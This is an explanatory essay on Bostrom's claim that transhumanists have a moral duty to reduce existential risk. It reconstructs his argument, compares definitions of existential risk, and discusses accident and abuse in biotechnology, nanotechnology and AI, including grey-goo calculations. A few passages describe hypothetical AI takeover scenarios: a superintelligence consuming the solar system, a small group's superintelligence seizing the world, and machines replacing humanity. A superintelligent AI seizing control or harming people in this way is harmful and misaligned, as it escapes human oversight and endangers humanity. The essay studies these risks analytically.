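# The transhumanist duty to reduce existential risk from biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

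## Transhumanism and where it states the duty

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. It became an organised movement around 1990. Many transhumanists expect much of this progress to come from biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, but some have long worried that the same technologies could end human history first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) drew a moral claim from this worry in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, writing that transhumanists have a duty to promote efforts to reduce existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of an outcome that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom argued for the duty in one dense paragraph and left two of the steps unstated.

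### Transhumanists and posthumans

Bostrom starts the FAQ from the premise that the human species in its present form is a comparatively early phase of its development. He formally defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. Members of the movement hold that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance human capacities, and by making them widely available. The field covers the "ramifications, promises, and potential dangers" of such technologies and the ethics of using them.

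Max More's older definition, which dates from 1990 and is repeated in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, has no such clause. It describes transhumanist philosophies as seeking to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form by means of science and technology. More adds that transhumanists need not believe in inevitable progress, that powerful technologies could cause damage "intentionally or unintentionally", and that a concern with rationality implies "proactively warding off risks". He presents caution about technology as part of being rational but does not call it a duty.

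A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that we would no longer call it unambiguously human. Bostrom's examples include an intellect as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates, immunity to disease and ageing, control over one's own moods and desires, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot reach. Such a being might be an artificial intelligence from the start, a human mind transferred to a computer (an "upload"), or a biological human whose many small augmentations add up to a profound one. The word does not imply that humans have died out. Transhumanists do not claim to be posthuman themselves, and Bostrom notes that there is currently no way for anyone to become posthuman.

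Transhumanism shapes what its supporters think humanity could lose. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, compares people with chimpanzees, which lack the intelligence to understand human ambitions or philosophy. People may be just as poorly equipped to imagine posthuman ways of living and thinking, some of which could be extremely valuable. He calls exploring them "the core transhumanist value".

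### The organisations

More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, was a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The institute ran conferences, and many people first met transhumanist ideas on its mailing list. More published the first version of his Principles of Extropy in 1990. By 2003 there were seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. None is devoted to the survival of the species.

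Early in 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). They wanted to bring together transhumanists of all political views and build a movement that academics would take more seriously. Its founding documents were the Transhumanist Declaration and the first version of the FAQ. By about 2005 the WTA had roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It later changed its name to Humanity+; the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* dates the change to 2009.

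Transhumanists disagreed about politics. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the extropians of the early 1990s as believers in laissez-faire economics. It contrasts them with the sociologist James Hughes, a leading organiser of the WTA, whose "democratic transhumanism" gives government a much bigger part in regulating new technologies for safety. Any statement of a common duty had to suit both camps, which may be one reason why the shared documents are firmer about the need to reduce risk than about who should reduce it.

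### Early statements of the risk

Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, lists ten prospects that he expects people to hear discussed in the coming years. The seventh is the extinction of intelligent life. "The risks are as enormous as the potential benefits," he writes, and his main example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, some of which might copy themselves. A terrorist group might obtain it before anyone had built adequate defences, and attackers might keep a lasting advantage over defenders. He also expects risks that nobody has yet imagined.

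However, Bostrom does not state a duty in the essay. He asks transhumanists to provoke the widest possible discussion and to plan for the long-term consequences of present actions as best they can. He changed the emphasis in a September 2001 postscript describing how his thinking had moved. There he writes that people might use technology destructively, "either by accident or malicious intent", and that planning to minimise such risks is now "a central concern". He later used the same pairing of accident and abuse in the FAQ.

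The Declaration went through a similar change. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message sent to a mailing list on 8 April 1998, Bostrom (1998) announced the version that "will have to do for now" and said that revisions would follow. He also tried out two one-sentence definitions of transhumanism, neither of which mentions danger.

Bostrom's history of the movement includes an early wording, in seven points, as an appendix. He dates it to 2002, so its wording may differ from the provisional text of April 1998. The fifth point describes two possible tragedies: technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions could keep the benefits of technology from arriving, or intelligent life could die out in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. None of the seven points calls for reducing the risk of extinction. Other points call for systematic research into coming developments, forums where people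 can debate what to do, and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. The third point argues for openness, because transhumanists think they have a better chance of turning technology to advantage by embracing it than by trying to ban it.

Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) were the original drafters of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, twenty-two people in all, among them More, Pearce and Bostrom. Several authors and organisations altered the text over the years, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the present eight-point version in March 2009. In that version the risks take up much more room:

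- Point 3 is an acknowledgement that humanity faces serious risks, "especially from the misuse of new technologies", and that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value.
- Point 4 is a call for research into these prospects and for careful deliberation on how to reduce risks and speed up beneficial applications. The forums and the social order of the early wording reappear here.
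- Point 5 makes the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding. It shares that rank with the preservation of life and health, the relief of grave suffering, and the improvement of human foresight and wisdom.
- Point 6 concerns policy. Those who make it should take both opportunities and risks seriously, respect individual rights, and consider their moral responsibilities towards future generations.

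The warning against technophobia and the claim that openness works better than prohibition are both gone. Point 5 says that reducing existential risks should be pursued as an urgent priority and "heavily funded". As a statement of duty this is incomplete, because it doesn't say who should do the work or pay for it. The declaration also gives no argument for the point, which is reasonable enough in a document of its kind.

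The Mormon Transhumanist Association, a religious group that affiliated with the WTA in 2006, has made the Declaration one of its two official positions. Its members read point 5 as a matter of stewardship and regard preventing catastrophic loss as a form of compassion.

### The passage in the FAQ

Only the FAQ gives an argument for the duty. Bostrom signed version 2.1 at Oxford in October 2003, and the WTA published it. He intended it as a consensus statement of the basics of "responsible transhumanism". Close to a hundred people contributed in some way, including Sandberg, More and Pearce, and Bostrom took responsibility for any remaining errors. The duty's standing is therefore unusual, because one philosopher formulated it on behalf of a movement.

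Version 3.0 is now online as Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a website that shares its title with Bostrom's early essay. Its account of the FAQ's origins differs in emphasis from his. Humanity+ credits the Extropy Institute as a source for version 1.0, names More as the originator of the definition of transhumanism, and dates the WTA's adoption of the document to 2001. Version 3.0 keeps the passage on the duty word for word, and even a sentence from 2003 stating that today's AI systems and their near-term successors pose no threat to human existence.

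In the passage, Bostrom answers "Yes" to the question of whether these future technologies are very risky and could even cause our extinction. He concludes that we urgently need to analyse the risks before they materialise and take steps to reduce them. He writes that biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence pose especially serious risks of accidents and abuse.

Bostrom then separates existential risks from endurable ones. An endurable risk is a risk of harm, however great, from which humanity as a whole could recover. His examples are car crashes, reactor meltdowns, floods and volcanic eruptions. These may kill everyone immediately exposed to them, but they leave humanity's long-term prospects intact. People have long experience with such hazards and have built institutions and technologies to guard against them, but they have almost no experience with existential risks.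 Bostrom writes that for most of the past people faced no significant existential risks, or only ones they could not affect, and that by definition no existential disaster has yet happened. He suggests that humanity may therefore be less well prepared for existential risks.

The last step in the argument is that reducing existential risk is a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. The conclusion follows immediately: "Transhumanists therefore recognize a moral duty to promote efforts to reduce existential risks."

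Bostrom then lists the gravest dangers of the coming decades: destructive uses of nanotechnology, biological warfare, badly or maliciously designed superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field), nuclear war, and something unknown. All except perhaps the last are of human making. Bostrom, who had published a fuller classification of existential risks the year before, thinks it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the total probability of such a disaster before humans can become posthuman at less than 20%, though he admits that any such figure has a large subjective element. In the next answer, on what to do about the risks, he rejects software designer Bill Joy's proposal that scientists stop research in the most dangerous fields.

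The FAQ's duty passage is the fullest statement, but Bostrom makes strong statements elsewhere. In *Transhumanist Values*, he calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project", because nobody will ever explore the posthuman realm if humanity goes extinct or permanently destroys its potential to develop. Two years later he wrote that if a machine could destroy the human race, one could regard it as a crime against humanity to proceed without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. In the same essay he describes existential risk as a central preoccupation only for "some transhumanists", naming himself, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. That is more modest than the FAQ, where the duty applies to transhumanists without qualification.

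### The argument in premises

With the missing steps supplied, the FAQ's argument looks like this:

1. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence pose risks of accident and abuse, and some of these risks are existential.
2. An existential disaster allows no recovery, so people must analyse and reduce the risks beforehand.
3. Humanity's long-term prospects are of very great value.
4. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, and self-interest alone supplies too little of it.
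5. Those who see this ought to contribute.
6. **Conclusion:** Transhumanists have a moral duty to promote the reduction of existential risk.

Bostrom states premise 1 outright. His sentence about accidents and abuse states the first half, and his list of dangers states the second. The list also includes nuclear war and unknown dangers, and elsewhere in the FAQ he discusses asteroids and particle accelerators. The conclusion therefore covers existential risks of every kind, although the three technologies make it urgent.

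Premise 2 is also in the text. Bostrom demands analysis before the risks materialise in the opening lines, and a few lines later he calls endurable disasters "recoverable". He leaves the reader to infer the connection, which is that people learn to manage floods and car crashes partly by living through them, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster that way. He states Premise 4 in full, including the free-rider problem.

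Bostrom relies on premise 3 without stating it. He never says in the passage that humanity's long-term prospects are valuable, or how valuable, but describing a disaster as one that would "cripple" the potential of intelligent life assumes that this potential is worth something. Without some such premise, the step from public goods to duty fails, because a public good must matter enough to create a duty. A town's firework display is also a public good that self-interest may well undersupply, yet hardly anyone would infer a moral duty to promote fireworks.

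He comes close to saying so in other answers. When he discusses how to reduce the risks, he calls the benefits of technology potentially "superabundant" and concludes that obtaining them at all matters more than obtaining them in the best possible form. When he asks whether transhumanists should attend to present problems instead, he writes that "humanity's entire future may depend" on how people manage the coming technological transitions. He makes clear that the stakes are very high, but not whether this is because of the benefit to people now alive or to people who will live only if there is no catastrophe.

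Premise 5, the moral principle that turns all this into an obligation, is only implicit in the word "therefore". Bostrom comes closest to stating it in the answer about present problems, where he observes that few resources go to transhumanist efforts and that one extra person can still make a significant difference. But that is a point about where effort does the most good, and a person could accept it and still regard the work as admirable but optional. Two other passages give motives that are not obviously moral. In one, he calls risk reduction "a top priority" because an existential disaster is the way for the transhumanist endeavour to fail completely. In the other, he lists making the world safer from existential risks among the things an individual can do to improve the odds of becoming posthuman, alongside signing up for cryonics (having one's body frozen after death in the hope of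 later revival).

Premise 5 also determines whom the duty binds. As worded, it applies to anyone who accepts the first four premises, whatever they think about life extension or uploading. Bostrom's sentence is about transhumanists, who "recognize" the duty, so other people could have the same duty without recognising it. He does not say what kind of duty it is. Earlier in the FAQ, he suggests that parents may have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic technologies for the good of their children, but adds that this is a matter for individual conscience, not law. He does not add this qualification to the duty to reduce existential risk, and in the next answer he writes of making the "enforcement of necessary regulation more feasible".

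## What existential risk means and why it includes lost potential

The FAQ's duty covers every existential risk, so its scope depends on what that term means. A year earlier, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had defined it as a risk of either the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The first part is fairly clear. Most of the disagreement concerns the second, because nobody can tell whether an event has curtailed humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is.

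### The grid

Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Setting probability aside, three levels of scope and two of intensity give six kinds of risk. The examples are his:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
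| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom's global endurable risks also include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, though either could be terminal for a persecuted people.

"Terminal" is wider than "fatal". It includes permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people. These cases are the best reason for including lost potential in the concept of existential risk. Someone serving a life sentence has survived but has lost most of what they hoped to do with their life, and Bostrom thinks something similar could happen to a whole species. The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner usually knows what they have lost and wants it back, whereas humanity might lose a future that nobody alive had ever wanted.

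Bostrom understands probability subjectively, as the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but he still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not be sure.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

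Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes, with names that allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. For example, people might ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.
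- In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the potential to develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after people have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, so that the survivors can never climb back.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A single uploaded mind might enhance itself until it far surpassed everyone else, and then stop anyone else from uploading.
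- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny amount of them.

In the whimper scenario, evolution among uploads and machine intelligences could run much faster than it does among humans, because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spent resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, meaning anything not fully productive, would lose ground to those that spent everything on competing. The winners might not be conscious. Bostrom suggests that the only remedy may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government, which could tax the non-hobbyists.

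Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity. A reader with no interest in becoming posthuman can easily see why a bang is a disaster, but must accept much of transhumanism to see every crunch as one.

### Technological arrest

Bostrom accepts the awkward consequence that, under his definition, an existential disaster can happen without anyone acting wrongly or dying early. This could occur in the crunch he calls "technological arrest", where the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that humanity never makes it. In another crunch, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement sets up a world government stable enough to stop technological progress for good.

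Bostrom writes that, under his definition of existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. He concludes, "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil." *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, makes the same claim on the grounds that humanity cannot fully realise its potential for creating value without advanced technology.

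The inference is valid, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a simpler future would be good. They will answer that Bostrom has stretched the word "disaster". The conclusion still matters greatly for the transhumanist duty, because if technological arrest is an existential disaster, then people who permanently give up advanced technology have failed in the duty to avoid one, however safe they have made themselves.

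### Four hard cases

Suppose that an all-out nuclear war kills most people but not everyone. The war was endurable, whatever the death toll, if the survivors' descendants rebuild, but it was a crunch if they remain at a primitive level for good. People living through the aftermath could not know which. Because Bostrom treats probability as subjective, a war is an existential *risk* as long as people cannot rule out the worst outcome. He excludes a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, on the grounds that it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, but he gives no argument for being so sure. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) is more hopeful about recovery. Bostrom expects people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain what would prevent recovery.

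Suppose that humanity lives in peace and good health for as long as the Earth remains habitable, but never becomes posthuman. This is an existential disaster by the definition of a crunch, but it may not be one by the grid. Bostrom explains there that a terminal harm either annihilates its victims or radically reduces their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", and these people already have the life they aspire to. The two parts of the 2002 paper therefore seem to conflict. Bostrom could reply that contentment proves little, since he illustrates a regime that ends progress with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers manufacture contentment. That is a good reply about people whose wishes someone else has shaped, but it doesn't apply to people who have looked carefully at posthuman life and declined it.

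In the third case, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the superintelligence can take over the world, the future may reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers. For Bostrom, whether this is a shriek depends on those values. A generous group might bring about a rich and varied posthuman world, which would not be an existential disaster even though nobody else had a say. Many people would call permanent private rule over the world a catastrophe for that reason alone. To call it an existential disaster in Bostrom's terms, they must count self-government as part of what makes a future desirable.

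He leaves room for that, since he admits that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, he notes that if a desirable future has to include most people now alive, then without life extension or widespread cryonics, even a smooth arrival at posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek, because almost all of them would be dead. He does not say whether a desirable future has to include them.

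Finally, machines might replace us and lack something we value. In Bostrom's 2013 version, they lack consciousness, so the future might be wealthy and capable but have no one to experience it. He counts this as an existential catastrophe. His 2002 definition handles replacement by machines less well. A superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life originating on Earth, so on a literal reading, that kind of life would not have gone extinct. Yet Bostrom lists this scenario among the bangs.

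For Bostrom, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not in itself a catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute says explicitly that humans could merge with intelligent machines, or replace themselves with them, without an existential catastrophe, unless the new beings' lives were far worse than ours. On Bostrom's account, it is an existential disaster if human beings live contentedly forever, but it may not be one if they die out and leave happier machines behind. Someone whose first loyalty is to human beings will probably think he has these two cases the wrong way round.

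### The objection from Cremer and Kemp

The existential risk scholars Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that such verdicts come from a contested picture of the good future. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total well-being in the universe; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very long run. Someone who holds all three will want a future containing enormous numbers of very happy posthumans and regard anything that permanently falls short as a catastrophe.

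Cremer and Kemp's main example is a contented society that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom puts this in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would find the two morally equivalent, and they object to studying the fate of all humanity through the values of a small and powerful minority.

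In 2013 Bostrom wrote that the other kinds of existential catastrophe are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, so he cannot reply that outcomes can share a category without being equally bad. Cremer and Kemp are right about technological arrest. They are less convincing when they tie the concept of existential risk to total utilitarianism, because a person could want humanity to explore posthuman ways of living without believing that more happy lives are always better.

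Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone knows enough about how societies respond to disasters to separate existential risks from catastrophic ones. The example of a nuclear war with survivors supports this doubt. They propose dividing the subject into four inquiries: the ethics of human extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the study of catastrophic risks and the study of extinction risks. Scientists could then estimate the likelihood of human extinction without first agreeing on the best possible future. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but they think researchers can make it less so by stating their assumptions openly.

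### Bostrom's reformulation

Bostrom had already revised his definition when Cremer and Kemp wrote, but their objection also applies to the new version. In 2013 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or threatens the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also enlarged the grid, so that scope runs from personal to pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations) and severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

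New classes replaced the old ones and were defined in terms of "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level it could feasibly reach. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity. In what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that irreparably wastes most of the value it could have achieved. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

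Bostrom defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so a humanity that never reaches technological maturity has stagnated, however good its life may be. The word "desirable" seems to let members of the contented society object that their development is desirable enough, but this would not change the classification. Only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a judgement of value.

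He softens the verdict in a note, saying that a mature civilisation need not use all its powers as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them. People who could become posthuman and decide against it have therefore not stagnated. Their choice might still be called a flawed realisation, but the flaw is hardly irremediable while they remain free to change their minds. Bostrom's later account can therefore accommodate people who knowingly decline posthuman life, provided they first acquire the ability to live it.

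Bostrom also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One might, for example, prevent a worse one. So classifying an outcome as an existential catastrophe cannot by itself create a duty to prevent it. The argument in the FAQ still needs its unstated premise about the value of humanity's long-term prospects.

Bostrom's best answer to the charge of utopianism is that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Nobody needs to believe in a posthuman paradise to accept that. However, Bostrom thinks it requires far greater intelligence and technological power than we have now. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which should keep enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity and would be foolish to hover to save fuel. A critic who thinks people could live well indefinitely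 with roughly their present powers will reject this comparison.

### Ord's definition

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without reference to posthumanity or technological maturity. It could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia, each of which would lock humanity into a bad set of futures. The contented society does not obviously qualify, because Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value".

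Ord, too, wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that he uses the word because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

Ord does not specify what humanity's potential consists of. He proposes that people first bring existential risk down to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because nobody can tell what threatens our potential before deciding what it is. Calling some futures dystopias already decides part of the question. They also find unstated techno-utopian values in Ord's book. His last chapter dwells admiringly on expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe but does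 not explain why humanity's potential requires farming. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's approach, because he states his transhumanism openly and readers can reject it.

This criticism of how Ord treats collapse and dystopia is fair, but it is weaker against the general idea of acting before everyone agrees on a goal. Cremer and Kemp concede that an asteroid strike, for instance, could remove many plausibly good options at once. People can try to prevent that without ranking the options.

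### Greaves and expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had earlier proposed a definition based on expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves develops this approach and argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

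She rejects the alternative of equating humanity's potential with the best future that is still possible. Suppose that a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out. The best future is still possible, so humanity's potential in this sense has not fallen, yet the takeover looks like an existential catastrophe. Expected value gives a more sensible result. With illustrative values of 100 for a free future and 1 for a future under the regime, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to about 2.

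Greaves's preferred definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". To make "large fraction" precise, let *E* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E(C)* its expected value if event *C* happens, and *E(X)* its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Leaving permanence aside, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

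*E* − *E(C)* > *α* × (*E* − *E(X)*)

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable. The probabilities are those that the available evidence supports, and "if *C* happens" has a causal sense. If people discover that their dictatorship is permanent, the discovery is terrible news, but it does not make their future any worse, so it is not a second catastrophe.

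On this account, a halt in technological progress is no longer automatically a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that never settling space may not count as an event, and one could say the same of never becoming posthuman. A permanent worldwide ban on the necessary technologies would be an event, but it would be a catastrophe only if it destroyed a large share of the future's expected value. That depends on how likely posthumanity was before the ban and how much it is worth. A transhumanist and a critic can therefore use the same formula with different estimates and see exactly where they disagree.

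Greaves's definition addresses the complaint about hidden values better than Ord's does, but it doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's complaint that such definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment. They ask how severe a loss has to be, and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves grants that any value of *α* is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks this is appropriate because the concept itself is vague. Her definition also assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She acknowledges that some people deny this, and says they would need a different benchmark.

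### What someone who rejects posthuman goals can accept

Someone who does not want a posthuman future can drop technological arrest from the list of disasters, along with any shriek or whimper that is bad only because it wastes posthuman possibilities. Extinction stays on the list, and Cremer and Kemp suppose that most people would agree on avoiding it. Permanent totalitarian rule probably stays too, since Greaves expects it to count as an existential catastrophe even for people who are not much troubled by early extinction. Collapse without recovery is less certain to stay. Cremer and Kemp doubt that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality would find a long future without industry abhorrent, although the deaths a collapse would involve are reason enough to prevent it.

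Scholars still disagree about what has to survive. Among definitions limited to extinction, Greaves prefers one that refers to the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Under that definition, the replacement of humanity by sentient machines would not count as extinction. Cremer and Kemp would rather study threats to *Homo sapiens*, whose living members can say what sort of future they want. Someone who rejects posthuman goals will probably side with Cremer and Kemp, and may then feel obliged to prevent a transition that some transhumanists would welcome.

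The difference hardly matters for a plague or a nuclear war that killed everyone, because neither humans nor posthuman descendants would be left. Leaving out crunches also changes little of Bostrom's practical programme, since in 2002 he judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised his readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

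## Accidents and abuse in biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

Bostrom's first premise is that some risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence are existential, meaning that humanity would never recover from the damage. Without this premise, the FAQ's duty would have little urgency. In 2002 and 2003 he supported the premise with two laboratory results, some engineering proposals and a good deal of reasoning about machines that nobody had built. More than twenty years later, part of that case can be checked.

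### Accident, abuse and arms race

An accident is unintended harm, while abuse, which many writers call misuse, is deliberate harm. The two need different precautions. Engineers can make an accident very unlikely by building a machine that stops when something goes wrong, but a person who wants to do harm will remove the part that stops it.

The danger of abuse also depends heavily on how many people have access to a technology. Suppose that each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of using it to kill everyone in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does so is

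1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a thousand people create a yearly risk of about 0.1%, and a million people create a risk of about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why Bostrom (2003) worries that engineering dangerous microbes may become possible for "increasing numbers of people". The risk could be intolerable even if almost all of those people were harmless.

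In an arms race, each government builds its weapons deliberately but none wants the war that may follow, so arms races count as neither accidents nor abuse. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two ways molecular nanotechnology could make such a race more dangerous than the nuclear one. Each rival could have an overriding incentive to build more weapons, which he calls arms race instability, or to strike first, which he calls crisis instability. Two roughly equal powers would then arm as fast as they could until some crisis started a war. Bostrom adds that foreseeing this would not be enough to prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

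He also admits that accident and abuse can overlap. Engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only in reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, governments also built large arsenals and kept them ready to launch at short notice, which made accidental war possible. A government may even make its control systems risky on purpose, because an opponent will fear a threat that nobody fully controls. If such a system fails, the resulting war is an accident caused by a risk the government took deliberately.

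### Why Bostrom groups the three technologies

Bostrom's discussions of these three technologies suggest two reasons for singling them out, though he does not explain the choice in the FAQ. The first is that their products may copy themselves. A virus multiplies in its hosts, a self-replicating nanomachine would multiply wherever it found material and energy, and a machine intelligence might copy itself almost instantly. A small release could therefore grow into a worldwide disaster without further effort by the person who started it. A reactor meltdown, by contrast, can poison a region but does not cause more meltdowns.

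The other reason is that knowledge matters more than rare materials. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs radioactive isotopes and large plants that inspectors can find. Bostrom thinks a nanotechnological weapon would need neither, and that many of its basic components would also have innocent uses. He also points out that scientists post the genetic sequences of viruses on the internet.

This second reason is weaker than it looks. Developers of the most capable AI models need enormous data centres, which are at least as conspicuous as a uranium plant, although a thief could copy a finished model as easily as any other file. A biologist needs practical skill as well as information. Nobody knows what an assembler would require, because nobody has made one.

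The same technologies can also protect people. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom again names all three as sources of the century's most severe existential risks, but also notes that biotechnology can provide better vaccines and diagnostics, that nanotechnology could offer even stronger protection, and that a superintelligence would surpass people at strategic thinking. So even if every hazard he describes is real, the world would not necessarily be safer without the technology. The first premise of his argument requires only that the hazards exist.

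### Grey goo

The engineer's version of the self-copying disaster comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book on nanotechnology. Drexler proposed an assembler with submicroscopic robotic arms controlled by a computer. The arms would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and add them to a workpiece step by step. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins from amino acids. An advanced assembler could build almost any chemically stable structure, including a copy of itself. Self-copying is a large part of its appeal, because it would make assemblers cheap in any quantity.

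Self-replication is also the source of the danger. Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. Bostrom argues in the FAQ that there is no reason to expect the ecological checks that keep ordinary organisms from multiplying without limit to contain a machine with a non-biological structure and its own chemistry.

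Robert Freitas made a first attempt to quantify the scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment. He explains that living things would be the natural target because they supply energy as well as material, and are about 23% carbon by weight, compared with roughly 0.03% for the rocks of the Earth's crust.

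He begins with a single replicator of about 70 million atoms, weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. All the carbon in the biosphere could support a final population weighing about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. With unhindered exponential growth, the mass after time *t* is

*M(t)* = *M₀* × e^(*t*/*τ*)

where *M₀* is the starting mass and *τ* the time a replicator takes to reproduce. Solving for *t* gives about 76 times *τ*. Freitas considers a replication time of 100 seconds reasonable, which would mean that the biosphere was gone in a little over two hours. The fastest known bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce and can digest only certain foods.

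Freitas then considers what would slow the replicators down, such as the time they need to travel. If the wind carried them from a single point at ten metres per second, they would need most of a month to cover the globe. A million evenly spaced release sites would cut this to about forty minutes. Only a planned release could start at so many sites, while an accident would normally start at one, so distance protects far more against accident than against abuse.

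Replicators could also run short of raw materials. The designs Freitas examined contain far more sulphur than living matter does, so a shortage of it could make them reproduce up to 41 times more slowly. A better design might avoid this problem.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes the chemical work would dissipate about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he puts near the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists, would take about twenty months to finish. Faster ones would cause more warming and be detected sooner. He concludes that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined in time for people to deploy defences. He also thinks that machines able to consume the whole biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to design and are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

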